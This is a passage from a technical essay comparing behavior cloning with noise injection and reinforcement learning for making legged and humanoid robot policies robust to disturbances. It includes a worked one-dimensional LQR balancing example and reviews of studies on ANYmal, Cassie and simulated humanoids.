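where σ is the strength of the noise and the training error covers clean and noisy runs. For T = 300 and σ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1,200. Exponential growth of only 5 percent per step would give a factor of more than two million.

The guarantee requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, and the dynamics, the expert and the copy to be smooth, meaning their slopes don't change abruptly. The noise must also stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness. Legged robots fit the smoothness assumption poorly, because the forces on a leg change abruptly when the foot lands. Zhang and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems that are smooth in pieces but have not proved it.

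Half of the demonstrations in their method contain no noise. They explain why with the example of an expert that moves any state to zero in one step and holds it there. With noise, each new state is the latest random push. In a system with many dimensions, almost all such pushes have nearly the same length, so the noisy states form a shell around zero and leave the middle empty. A policy trained to copy the expert could match it at every recorded point and still be wrong at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. One clean run would expose the error. More generally, the policy learns from the noisy runs how to return to the path, and the clean runs keep it accurate once it is there.

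### The HalfCheetah and Humanoid experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on newer versions of two of the bodies used for DART. They varied the noise, trained five copies per setting, and scored each copy on the reward it earned in 100 runs of up to 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise clearly improved on plain cloning and did about as well as DAgger and DART, which collected the same number of demonstrations over five rounds. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DAgger was less reliable because its early students were poor, and DART because it shaped its noise too aggressively.

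Further HalfCheetah tests supported details of the theory. Policies failed badly when they were trained with the noisy command as the label instead of the expert's intended action. The proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it looks at the sensors again. This helped a simulated robot arm whose low-level controller already made it stable. But it was disastrous on HalfCheetah, which isn't stable by itself, even though better data had worked there.

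These results conflict with those of Laskey and colleagues, who found in 2017 that untuned noise of equal strength in all directions worked poorly and led to unsafe policies. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. Their untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 for each control, while the strongest noise Zhang and colleagues used had a standard deviation of about 0.4 per control on HalfCheetah and about 0.06 on Humanoid. If the controls had the same units in both studies, the 2017 noise was roughly 2.5 times as strong as the HalfCheetah noise and 16 times as strong as the Humanoid noise. Laskey and colleagues also added noise to every demonstration, whereas Zhang and colleagues added it to half of them.

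The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about legged robots. First, both experts were RL policies, trained with the SAC and TQC algorithms, so the copies may have inherited corrections that a reward had shaped. Second, nobody pushed the copies during the tests, which measured only whether they could cope with their own errors. The theorem covers the same thing. The results would extend to kicks only if a kick led to states that the noise had also reached, which is a question for humanoid tests of noise-injected cloning.

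### Where the corrections come from

Critics can object that labels only pass on an ability to recover that the expert already has. The theoretical results support this objection. DAgger's bound is useful only when u is small, which means that the expert can undo a mistake, and the noise-injection guarantee assumes that the robot is stable under the expert's control. If the expert falls after a shove, its labels will teach the student to fall in the same way, however many shoves the training data includes. Exposure therefore explains how the student acquires the expert's ability to recover but not how the expert acquired it, which these critics would attribute to RL.

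The usual reply is that the expert need not have learned by RL. People provided the corrections for the kart and the mustard bottle, and a planner provided them for Mario. In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), Oh, Sasaki and colleagues extended DART to tasks with several equally good actions. Their expert in simulation was a PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A robot arm also learned to sweep boxes off a table from demonstrations, and they report that policies trained with noise did better than those trained without it. For walking, the natural candidate for the expert is MPC.

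The reply works only where such an expert exists. There was none for ANYmal's fall recovery in 2019, so RL had to discover the movements. An expert may also rely on information that the student lacks. The Mario planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each button press, while the student saw only features of the screen. If the right correction depends on something the student can't sense, such as the friction under a foot, more labels won't remove the error. An RL policy with the same sensors has the same limitation, so this doesn't favor either view.

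### What the exposure view predicts

If exposure to disturbed states produces recovery, a copy should recover about as well as its teacher once its training data cover those states. The gap between them should shrink as coverage widens and stay roughly constant when the extra data are clean, as it did in the kart game. Whether RL produced the teacher also shouldn't matter, as long as the teachers compared recover equally well. It would count against this view if a copy still fell more often than its teacher despite dense labels in the relevant states and a network large enough to fit them.

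If exposure to disturbed states produces recovery, a policy trained with RL but without pushes or randomization should tolerate disturbances about as large as those caused by exploration noise and fail under larger ones. If it recovered from much larger ones, exposure could not be the whole explanation.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train policies for the Mini-Cheetah quadruped, rewarding them for tracking motions recorded from an MPC-based controller. In simulation with noisy estimates of the body's state, a policy trained without randomization followed speed commands less accurately than one trained with it, but still did better than the MPC-based controller. The robot did not fall under any of the three. This is some early evidence that randomization helps, though its absence didn't make the policy fragile in this fairly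 mild test.

The randomized policy had also trained with pushes that changed the body's velocity by up to 1 m/s. It could resist some pushes, but Miller and colleagues found that it didn't take recovery steps when the robot was far from the reference motion. Defenders of exposure can attribute this to pairing the pushes with reference motions that came from scripted walking on flat ground and contained no recovery steps to imitate. Defenders of the outcome view can reply that a reward for staying upright might have produced those steps with the same pushes.

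## A one-dimensional balancing problem worked through

A balancing problem with one number for its state is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows separately what disturbances and the training signal each contribute. Let x be how far a body leans from upright, u the correction that the policy applies, and w a random disturbance that averages zero:

next x = 1.2x + u + w

Without correction, the lean grows by 20 percent per step. The policy is u = −kx, so training only has to find the gain k. The cost at each step is x² + u², which penalizes both leaning and effort. Minimizing this cost is the same as maximizing a reward of −(x² + u²). Control engineers call this a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem.

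Under the policy, the next lean is (1.2 − k)x + w. Leans fade over time if 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, so any k between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps the body balanced. Learning any gain in that range gives a working correction, and the best correction is the gain with the lowest penalty.

### The best gain

Suppose the lowest possible future cost from a lean of x is px², where p is an unknown number. We can ignore w for now because it only adds a constant. The best policy chooses u to minimize the cost of this step plus the future cost from the next state:

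x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −kx, with

k = 1.2p / (1 + p)

Substituting this back in, and requiring the total to equal px², gives the scalar Riccati equation:

p = 1 + 1.44p / (1 + p), or p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0

The positive root is p ≈ 1.952, so k ≈ 0.7935, and each step leaves about 41 percent of the previous lean. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives the matrix form of both formulas for systems with many state variables.

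With disturbances switched on, the long-run average cost per step, in units of the variance of w, is

cost(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

The cost is 1.95 at the best gain. A gain of 0.4 also keeps the body balanced, but its cost is 3.22. The best gain depends on how the cost function weighs effort against leaning. The best gain would fall to 0.49 if the weight on effort were ten times as large, and rise to 1.10 if it were a tenth as large.

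### Cloning with and without noise

An expert with k = 0.7935 provides demonstrations that start at x = 0, with w switched off. The expert never leaves x = 0, so every recorded pair is x = 0, u = 0. A student with gain k has squared error (−k × 0 − 0)² = 0, so every k fits perfectly.

Something other than the data then has to settle the choice. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, fit linear policies by regression with a small penalty on large gains. With that penalty, these recordings would produce a student with k = 0. If this student starts with an error of 0.01, its lean after 20 steps is

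0.01 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.38

The expert's gain would have reduced the same error to about 0.0001 in five steps. This is compounding error in its simplest form.

With noise injected, the expert leaves x = 0 and the labels become −0.7935x. Without a penalty, regression gives

k = −Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 0.7935

One nonzero state is enough, no matter how weak the noise is. A demonstration that began off balance would work too. If the recording stored the noisy command instead, the estimate would have a random error of about 0.91/√N after N steps, or 0.09 after 100 steps.

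Regression recovers the expert's gain whether or not that gain is good. If the expert uses k = 0.4, the student learns k = 0.4 and performs 65 percent worse than it would with the best gain. Training on more disturbances would still produce k = 0.4.

A designer who knows the dynamics also doesn't need exposure. The Riccati calculation used the coefficient 1.2 and no recorded states. Palan and colleagues build knowledge of the dynamics into cloning by requiring the student's gain to be optimal for some quadratic cost. In our example, any cost with positive weights on x² and u² gives a best gain between 0.37 and 1.2, which rules out k = 0 without any data. Palan and colleagues tested this on random systems with four state variables and a very noisy expert. With few demonstrations, ordinary regression sometimes produced policies with infinite cost, but the constrained version never did. Simchowitz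 and colleagues likewise note that their proof of exponential error growth depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics.

### Reinforcement learning from rest

RL has the same difficulty if the body starts at x = 0 and nothing disturbs it. Every k produces a lean of 0, a correction of 0 and a cost of 0. The formula that Fazel and colleagues derive for the gradient shows why training can't begin. For one state variable it is

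gradient = 2 × [(1 + pₖ)k − 1.2pₖ] × Σx²

Here pₖ is the total cost of using gain k from a lean of 1, with no further disturbance, and Σx² is the sum of the squared leans along the run. The bracket depends on the cost and the dynamics and is zero at the best gain. Σx² depends on the states visited. If the body never leaves 0, Σx² is zero, so the gradient is zero for every k.

A nonzero starting lean fixes this. With a starting lean of x = 1 and a gain of k = 0.5, the gradient is −4.77. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.05 raises k to 0.74 and lowers the cost from 2.45 to 1.96, close to the minimum of 1.95. Starting at x = 0.1 would make the gradient a hundred times smaller but would not change the best gain.

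Exploration noise works as well. Let the policy choose

u = −kx + σz

where z is random with variance 1 and σ sets the strength of the noise. *On the Global Convergence of Actor-Critic* (2019) uses this kind of policy to encourage exploration. At the first step x is still 0, so k has no effect, but the noise makes the body lean, and from the second step onwards different gains have different costs. The average cost is

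σ²pₖ + σ²

Doubling σ quadruples the cost at every gain but doesn't change which gain minimizes it. The same goes for w. Palan and colleagues give the general rule that the optimal gain in an LQR problem depends on the costs and the dynamics, but not on the covariance of the additive disturbance. So training with harder pushes would not produce a stronger correction in this system. It may still be useful on a real robot, where Xie and colleagues attribute some abilities they never explicitly trained to the random states encountered in training.

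RL also needs a starting gain with finite cost. At k = 0, any lean grows forever, so the total cost is infinite. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles this by discounting future costs heavily at first and relaxing the discount later. If each step counts half as much as the one before, k = 0 has a finite cost and the best gain is 0.54. That gain balances the body, so training can continue from there with less discounting.

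### Randomized dynamics

Dynamics randomization changes the best gain because it changes the coefficient 1.2, which multiplies the lean. Suppose the coefficient varies independently at each step, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, give the Riccati equation for this case. For our example it gains one term, the variance of the coefficient times p:

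p = 1 + 0.25p + 1.44p / (1 + p)

The solution is p ≈ 2.740, and k = 1.2p/(1 + p) rises to about 0.879. A change in the coefficient moves the body more when it is leaning further, so it is worth using more effort to keep the lean small.

A clone of the original expert keeps k = 0.7935 even if its demonstrations come from the randomized system, because the expert still labels every state x with the action −0.7935x. The clone's average cost is 2.79, which is 1.7 percent more than the 2.74 achieved by the best gain. RL on the randomized system would remove this difference, but so would cloning an expert designed for that system. RL's advantage here is therefore over cloning this particular expert, not over cloning in general.

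The difference is small partly because the variation is mild. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the clone's average cost would be about 66 and the best policy's would be 12.3. Above about 0.91, the clone's average cost is infinite, although other gains can keep the average cost finite for any standard deviation below 1.

Fujinami and colleagues point out that step-by-step variation gives robustness mainly in an average sense. Ordinary dynamics randomization instead keeps each value for a whole episode. Suppose the coefficient is 0.7 in half the episodes and 1.7 in the other half. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before, but the best gain is now about 1.06.

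| Coefficient | Best gain | Cost at best gain | Cost at k = 0.7935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.2 | 0.79 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Varies every step, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| Varies every step, standard deviation 0.9 | 1.11 | 12.3 | 66 |
| 0.7 or 1.7 for a whole episode | 1.06 | 3.02 | 5.39 |

The clone's penalty is now 79 percent higher than the best policy's. When the coefficient is 1.7, it stays there until the episode ends, and 91 percent of the lean remains after each step. If the values were 0.6 and 1.8, the clone would fall over in every episode with the higher value, although any gain between 0.8 and 1.6 would keep the system upright at both values.

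The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) helps show why the gain rises. It solves for a new gain by weighting each system by how far its state strays. At the clone's gain, the variance of the lean is 5.6 when the coefficient is 1.7 and 1.0 when it is 0.7, so the system closer to failure dominates the update. A full update overshoots to k = 1.48, where the average cost is 5.82, higher than before. The algorithm therefore takes a smaller step that keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost. Half the step gives k = 1.14 and a cost of 3.10.

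Even with the same two systems, the best gain depends on the objective. Minimizing the average cost gives k = 1.06, with costs of 2.42 and 3.62 in the two systems. Minimizing the worse of the two costs gives k = 1.2, with a cost of 3.25 in both.

If a learner doesn't know the dynamics, exposure determines whether it can learn a correction, and the reward or the expert determines which correction it learns. In RL, exposure and reward are not fully independent, because randomizing the dynamics also changes the average reward that the learner maximizes.

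### What the example leaves out

A legged robot has limited torque, so suppose u can't exceed 1 in size. The largest lean the body can hold is then 5, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. A larger lean grows whatever the gain is.

A robot that leans too far has to move its support by taking a step, rather than push harder against the lean. A single gain can't represent the switch from pushing to stepping, and demonstrations with small leans contain no examples of it. The strength of the noise therefore matters on a legged robot in a way it doesn't in this one-dimensional problem, because weak noise may never produce a state where stepping is the right response.

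The linear policy also makes generalization too easy. A correction recorded at x = 0.01 determines the policy's response at x = 3, whereas a neural network could fit the first state and be wrong at the second. The example also does not need the clean runs that Zhang and colleagues mix with noisy ones. Those runs prevent an error that can grow with the square of the policy's curvature and the fourth power of the noise strength, and a linear policy has no curvature.

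Changes in contact also interrupt control, because a foot in the air can't push on the ground. If the foot took five time steps to land, the lean would grow by a factor of about 2.5 before any correction began. The policy would have to account for the landing in advance, so its best action would depend on the timing of the gait as well as the lean.

Finally, the policy sees x exactly and immediately. A real robot has to estimate some quantities, and Xie and colleagues report that their estimate of body velocity could be biased by accumulated sensor error. Delay alone can reverse the ranking of the gains. If the policy acts on the lean from one step earlier, then

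next x = 1.2x − k × (previous x) + w

and only gains between 0.2 and 1 keep the body balanced. The clone's 0.79 still works, but the 1.06 that was best for the randomized coefficient makes the body oscillate more and more widely until it falls.

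## Whether a copied policy keeps its teacher's robustness

In teacher–student training, RL trains a teacher policy, and supervised learning then trains a student policy to reproduce the teacher's actions. This last stage uses no reward, and only the student runs on the robot. A student given good labels in disturbed states should recover about as well as its teacher if the exposure view is right, but fall more often if the outcome view is right.

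### A blind quadruped and its privileged teacher

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used this method to get ANYmal across rough ground without cameras. The robot sensed only through its joint encoders and inertial measurement unit, so it couldn't detect a step until a leg hit it.

The teacher trained in simulation with TRPO. Besides the robot's own readings, it received privileged information that only a simulator can supply, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction under each foot and any outside force on the trunk. One part of the network compressed this information into 64 numbers, and later layers combined those with the robot's readings to choose an action. The action adjusted a preset stepping motion by changing how fast each leg cycled and where each foot should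 go.

The reward favored moving and turning as commanded, with a steady trunk and smooth steps, and it penalized collisions and high torque. A small term rewarded the robot for swinging its feet higher than the surrounding ground. No term specifically rewarded recovery from a push or a slip.

The student had no privileged information. It took in the last two seconds of sensor readings, and its loss was

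(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's 64 numbers − student's 64 numbers)²

The second term of the loss trains the student to infer from its recent motion the information that the teacher got from the simulator. Lee and colleagues used DAgger, so the teacher labeled states that the student had reached through its own errors. The loss contains no reward. The teacher took about 12 hours to train on a desktop computer, and the student took about 4.

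Both stages used an adaptive terrain curriculum. The simulator built hills, steps and stairs from a few parameters, such as step height. For each terrain, the algorithm measured the fraction of time steps when the robot moved faster than 0.2 m/s in the commanded direction. It chose terrains more often if this fraction was between 0.5 and 0.9 and kept varying them slightly at random, so the terrain became more difficult as the policy improved. When Lee and colleagues instead drew terrains evenly from the whole range, the teacher did significantly worse, because it often fell early on terrain that was too difficult and learned little from those episodes. So the choice of states affected RL as well as imitation. Training also included outside forces on the trunk, noisy sensor readings and friction coefficients as low as 0.1.

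### The student outside the simulator

Lee and colleagues tested the real ANYmal robot on a 16.8 cm step, which is higher than it lifts its feet in a normal walk. A front foot hit the face of the step, and the robot cleared the step with that foot on the next swing. In such cases the left front foot rose as high as 22.5 cm, compared with at most 12.9 cm on flat ground. The robot also reacted when its shin hit an obstacle, a collision that a scripted reflex triggered by foot contact would have missed.

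Lee and colleagues point out that nobody specified this foot-trapping reflex during training. But they did reward foot clearance, and the teacher was given the height of the step before reaching it. A plausible explanation is that RL taught the teacher to lift its feet over steps, and imitation taught the student to do the same once a collision had revealed the step. Two of their results fit this explanation. Students with shorter histories failed more often on steps, particularly when the hind legs reached them. A separate network, trained to decode the student's internal values, could reconstruct the shape of the step after the collision.

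They also attached a 10 kg payload, 22.7 percent of the robot's weight, although training had never simulated one. The loaded robot crossed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while a conventional model-based controller crossed none. The decoder's output showed the payload as a downward force on the trunk. Training had included forces on the trunk, so the payload may have been closer to the training conditions than it sounds.

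All the simulated ground was rigid, but the robot walked through mud, snow, moss, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. In a forest where the conventional controller often failed, the student never failed. Two ANYmal robots used the student policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground sites, and completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. Those four hours are a small sample, compatible at 95 percent confidence with a true rate of one failure every 80 minutes.

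The student policy that crossed the mud and completed the missions learned by imitating its teacher. Lee and colleagues describe the controller as trained by reinforcement learning, but this is true only of the teacher.

### Comparisons with the teacher and with direct RL

The experiments give little evidence of how much robustness the student lost. One plot compares the average rewards of the teacher and a student given 0.4 seconds of history, on randomly chosen simulated terrain. Lee and colleagues give no figures for the difference, and they don't report how the teacher performed when pushed. The student's last layers also started with weights copied from the teacher, so the student had some of what the teacher had learned from reward before imitation began.

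Lee and colleagues also used RL to directly train the network that takes 0.4 seconds of history as input, with the teacher's reward and settings but only the student's inputs. In five training runs, it failed to learn to balance and walk, and it couldn't manage a slope or a step. The same network learned to walk by imitating the teacher. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of direct RL to a sparse training signal. With imitation, privileged information let the teacher improve quickly, and the student then got a target action in every state it reached.

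This is evidence that reward isn't always the better training signal, at least for that network and amount of training. But the teacher that produced the labels needed a reward to learn. Imitation made the reward easier to use by letting RL solve a simpler problem first.

### A humanoid clone with and without disturbances

Lee and colleagues gave their student both expert labels and disturbed states, so their results can't show how much the disturbed states contributed. In *SCDP*, Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the disturbances and kept the expert the same.

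Their expert was an RL policy that tracked recorded human walking on a simulated Unitree G1. For the main version of their method, they recorded 5,200 runs, a little over four hours of motion, and trained a student on the recordings without letting it act. The student was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and uses a network to turn them, over several steps, into a plausible series of actions for the recent sensor readings. The robot executes only the first action before the policy generates a new series.

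Carroll and colleagues tried five strengths of action noise during recording, each with and without pushes. They tested the resulting students with random velocity kicks of ±0.5 m/s every 1 to 3 seconds. For a robot of about 35 kg, a 0.5 m/s kick is an impulse of 17.5 N·s. In the standard version of this test, a trial lasted 15 seconds and succeeded only if the robot stayed up throughout.

| Noise in the data | Pushes in the data | Success standing | Success at 0.5 m/s | Success at 1.0 m/s |
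|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.5% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| None | Yes | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| 0.06 | No | 78.4% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| 0.06 | Yes | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.12 | No | 81.6% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.12 | Yes | 87.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.18 | No | 82.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.18 | Yes | 97.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 0.24 | No | 70.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.24 | Yes | 88.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

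Each 15-second trial contains about seven kicks. If kicks cause all the falls and each kick is equally dangerous, the student trained on clean data survived about 82 percent of individual kicks at 0.5 m/s, and the one trained with pushes survived 99.7 percent. The same reward-trained expert labeled the data for both students, so the one trained on clean data picked up only part of what the expert had learned about recovery.

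The theory of noise injection covers a student's own errors but not outside pushes. Even so, students trained with noise alone, at a strength of 0.18, succeeded in more than 99 percent of walking trials. The noise must therefore have led the expert into many of the same states as pushes do, or into states similar enough for the network to generalize. In standing trials, noise alone never gave more than 82.4 percent success. One possible reason is that noise rarely forces a standing robot to take a step, so the recordings contain few examples of stepping to regain balance. When training also included pushes, standing success fell from 99.3 to 87.1 percent and then rose to 97.5 percent as the noise increased, which is hard to explain. With swings this large, small differences among these standing results mean little.

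Carroll and colleagues don't report the expert's success rate in this test, but it can't exceed 100 percent, so a student that succeeds 98.2 percent of the time has lost at most 1.8 percentage points. The final version of the method succeeded in 99.8 percent of trials. Scores this close to the maximum would hide a difference that harder kicks might reveal.

A harder test, in which the robot had to follow recorded motions that weren't in the training data, did show a loss. The expert succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, the final student 93.2 percent and plain behavior cloning 31.2 percent. For this task, the training data contained one run per motion instead of 40. The expert could also detect how far it had drifted from the recorded path, while the student couldn't. Either difference could explain the 5.8-point gap between them.

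Carroll and colleagues also ran their student on a real G1, but without measured pushes. Huang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseLoco*, had already trained a diffusion policy entirely on recordings and used it on real legged robots. They made the recordings under varied dynamics and commands, so the data weren't limited to one steady walk either.

### Intended and executed actions as labels

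*PDP* (Truong, Piseno and colleagues, 2024) tested noise-injected cloning on simulated human characters. It compared two kinds of training label, the expert's intended actions and the executed ones.

One of Truong and colleagues' tasks used recordings of a person being pushed at the hip while walking on a treadmill. The pushes came from four directions, with forces of 7.5 or 15 percent of body weight. They trained a separate RL expert to reproduce each recorded response under the same push. They then copied all the experts into one diffusion policy and counted a success if the character stayed up for six seconds after a push.

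| Recorded states | Label | Success after pushes | Success tracking motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Intended action | 3.36% | 68.8% |
| Disturbed by noise | Executed action, with noise | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Disturbed by noise | Intended action | 100% | 93.5% |

The paper's text gives 66.9 percent instead of 59.5 for the noisy labels after pushes, but this doesn't change the ranking. The 3.36 percent overstates how weak clean data is in general, because without noise the push task had only 14 different runs to learn from, compared with 3,626 for the tracking task.

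When noise swings a leg too far to the left, the expert's intended action brings it back, but the executed action is that correction plus new random noise. Regression could average out such noise in the one-dimensional balancing problem, but a diffusion policy learns the full distribution of actions and samples from it, so it may reproduce the noise. Truong and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for why training on noisy labels did slightly worse than training on clean data in the tracking task.

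Success after pushes also varied with the strength of the noise. In a version of the policy that predicted six actions at a time, the success rate was 97.9 percent at a noise level of 0.08, 100 percent at 0.12 and 90.5 percent at 0.16.

The executed action is still useful as an input. Carroll and colleagues gave their student a history that included the noisy actions the robot had carried out. The student can infer something about the robot's motion from its response to a command, but only if the history contains the command that caused the response. When they replaced the executed actions with the intended ones and kept the rest of the method the same, the share of waypoints the robot reached fell from 89.2 to 9.7 percent.

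PDP also directly compares copied policies with an RL teacher on motions that none of them had trained on, though without pushes. The teacher, which had supplied most of the training data, tracked 96.4 percent of the motions. Truong and colleagues report both 96.4 and 97.1 percent for their diffusion policy, and 97.8 percent for an ordinary network trained on the same labels. Copying caused no measurable loss here, although the students had slightly better instruction than that teacher alone could give, because a few specialist policies had supplied data for motions it couldn't track.

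### Adding a reward after cloning

If the lack of a reward limits a student's robustness, further training with RL should improve it. *SCRIPT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid that follows written instructions such as "a person walks forward".

They trained separate RL experts on subsets of a large motion collection and recorded them with weak action noise, storing the intended actions, as Truong and colleagues had done. After cloning these recordings, they continued training with PPO. The reward measured both how closely the body matched a reference motion and how well the whole movement matched the text. An extra loss kept the policy close to the clone.

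To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues pushed the pelvis horizontally for 0.2 seconds. Both versions received pushes with the same directions and timing.

| Push | Falls after cloning | Falls after cloning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48% | 1.38% |
| 400 N | 4.04% | 3.40% |
| 600 N | 10.42% | 9.48% |
| 800 N | 27.36% | 25.15% |

The 800 N push delivers 160 N·s, enough to change the velocity of a 70 kg body by about 2.3 m/s. In nearly three quarters of their runs with this push, the clones did not fall in the first two seconds. RL consistently helped, preventing about 16 percent of the falls at 400 N and 8 percent at 800 N, but the clones already had most of the robustness.

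The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because RL also exposed the policy to the states that its own actions led to. Expert labels in those states might have prevented the same falls. On the other hand, the extra loss may have reduced RL's benefit by limiting how much it could change the clone. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the original experts fell after these pushes, so we can't tell how much robustness the clone had lost.

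Further RL can also make a copied policy less stable if the reward doesn't favor stability. Without pushes, the clone completed 97.67 percent of the intended duration on average. RL with the full reward raised this to 98.08 percent, but RL with only the text reward lowered it to 93.62 percent, even though the policy was again learning from its own runs. RL with only the motion-matching reward raised it to 98.74 percent, but the character followed instructions less well.

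### Cassie and the cost of an imperfect estimate

The clearest evidence that copying can reduce robustness comes from Cassie, a two-legged robot. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds on Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method. RMA begins with an RL policy that has privileged information. The simulator supplies 147 numbers describing friction, masses and other properties, and a network compresses them into eight, which the policy uses to adjust its walk.

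A real robot doesn't have those eight numbers, so supervised learning trains another network, the estimator, to estimate them from about two seconds of motion. The estimator supplies its estimate to a policy that RL has already trained, whereas the student of Lee and colleagues copies actions. The estimator trains on states that the robot reaches while using the estimator's output, much as in DAgger.

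On Cassie, the estimates remained inaccurate, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers may not be fully recoverable from the sensor data. They corrected for this by freezing the estimator and training the policy further with PPO, now with the imperfect estimates as input. They called the result A-RMA.

| Version | Average time before a fall | Average return | Average jerk of the joints |
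|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with privileged information | 14.2 s | 340.0 | 0.28 |
| RMA, with estimates | 11.4 s | 273.6 | 0.92 |
| A-RMA, after more RL | 14.0 s | 335.8 | 0.30 |

Replacing the true numbers with estimates shortened the average run by 2.8 seconds, and further RL recovered 2.6 seconds of that. The exact sizes are uncertain because these averages come from only ten runs of up to 20 seconds each. A-RMA also had 2,000 more rounds of RL than RMA. The loss didn't appear in every test. In a different simulator, both RMA and A-RMA kept Cassie upright at a friction coefficient of 0.2, below the training minimum of 0.3, though RMA drifted further sideways.

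One baseline in that simulator was a policy trained with RL but without the estimates. It carried out all 147 combinations of forward and sideways speed that Kumar and colleagues tried, but needed a friction coefficient of at least 0.3. Direct RL from a robot's own sensors can therefore work, although it failed in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. This policy imitated reference motions during training, which may have made learning easier.

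### Missing information or missing reward

RMA lost performance on Cassie mostly because its original policy had learned to rely on accurate numbers and had never trained with inaccurate ones. A-RMA fixed this with further RL. It used the same sensors and the same imperfect estimates, yet lasted almost as long as the policy with privileged information, so missing information can't explain most of RMA's loss.

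Supervised learning might have fixed it too. In simulation, the true eight numbers are always available, so the original policy could have used them to label each state with an action. A new policy could then have learned to produce those actions from the estimates. Kumar and colleagues didn't try this, so their result shows that a reward was sufficient for the repair but not that it was necessary.

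Carroll and colleagues recovered a larger loss of robustness without using a reward. In their test with kicks, a student trained by plain behavior cloning succeeded 70.1 percent of the time with a measurement of the pelvis's velocity and 5.0 percent without it. Their full method, which also trained the student to predict the robot's full state, including the missing velocity, reached 99.8 percent without that measurement. In another test, four time steps of history, less than a tenth of a second, were enough to reach 99.5 percent. The sensor readings already contained enough information about the velocity, but the student trained by plain cloning hadn't learned to extract it.

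Some information is unavailable to the student, however. In the version of the balancing problem where the coefficient is either 0.7 or 1.7 for a whole episode, a teacher given the coefficient uses the best gain for each value, while a student that senses only the current lean has to use one gain for both.

| Policy | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the coefficient | 0.39 or 1.30 | 2.24 |
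| Student cloned from the teacher's runs | 0.86 | 3.82 |
| Student trained with DAgger | 0.98 | 3.09 |
| Best single gain, which RL would find | 1.06 | 3.02 |

Cloning averages the teacher's two gains, giving more weight to episodes with larger leans. DAgger trains on the student's own runs, in which the body leans much further when the coefficient is 1.7. Those episodes therefore get more weight, which raises the gain and lowers the cost. The DAgger student's cost is still 0.85 higher than its teacher's. Of that gap, 0.78 comes from information the student lacks, and a policy trained by RL on the same input would have it too. The other 0.07 comes from matching the teacher's actions instead of minimizing the cost.

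A student with memory could avoid most of this loss. After one step, it could estimate the coefficient as (next lean − correction) / lean. The random disturbance adds error to this estimate, but more steps improve it. ANYmal's student could similarly infer the ground beneath it from its two-second history.

Averaging is more harmful when the teachers respond to similar states with distinct movements. The person in the PDP recordings didn't always respond to the same push in the same way, so the experts that reproduced those responses could give conflicting labels for similar states. An ordinary network trained to minimize squared error tends towards the average of such labels, which may be a step that none of the experts would take. An ordinary network and a diffusion policy trained on the same data both always survived the pushes used in training. When the timing, force and direction varied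 at random, the ordinary network succeeded 81 percent of the time and the diffusion policy 96.3 percent. Truong and colleagues offer averaging as an explanation for this difference. Neither student had a reward, so the difference came from how each network represented the labels.

### What the teacher's labels contain

The last stage of training therefore doesn't need a reward if a capable teacher can label enough disturbed states. The humanoid and character studies support this better than the ANYmal study, because their students were new networks with no weights copied from the teachers. In the humanoid study, training the teacher with a reward was also not enough to make the student robust, since a student trained on clean recordings of the same teacher usually fell.

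Defenders of the outcome view can accept both points, because the labels still came from a reward-trained teacher. The expert that Carroll and colleagues used took about four days to train with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots, and the student took about one day to learn from recordings of it. Supervised learning didn't have to search for good corrections because PPO had already found them.

Teachers also differ in how much of a correction comes from reward. In the PDP experiment, the person on the treadmill had already shown where to step after each push, and RL found the joint commands to reproduce that response. Lee and colleagues' reward included no recorded recoveries, so their teacher had to find its own within the preset stepping motion.

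To separate the effects of reinforcement learning and disturbances, researchers would have to change how the teacher was trained while keeping the disturbances in the recordings the same. None of these studies did this. Their teachers also faced disturbances during training. The ANYmal teacher faced outside forces and slippery ground, and the PDP experts faced the pushes they later demonstrated. Even if a student copied such a teacher perfectly, it would remain unclear whether reinforcement learning or the disturbances had made the teacher robust.

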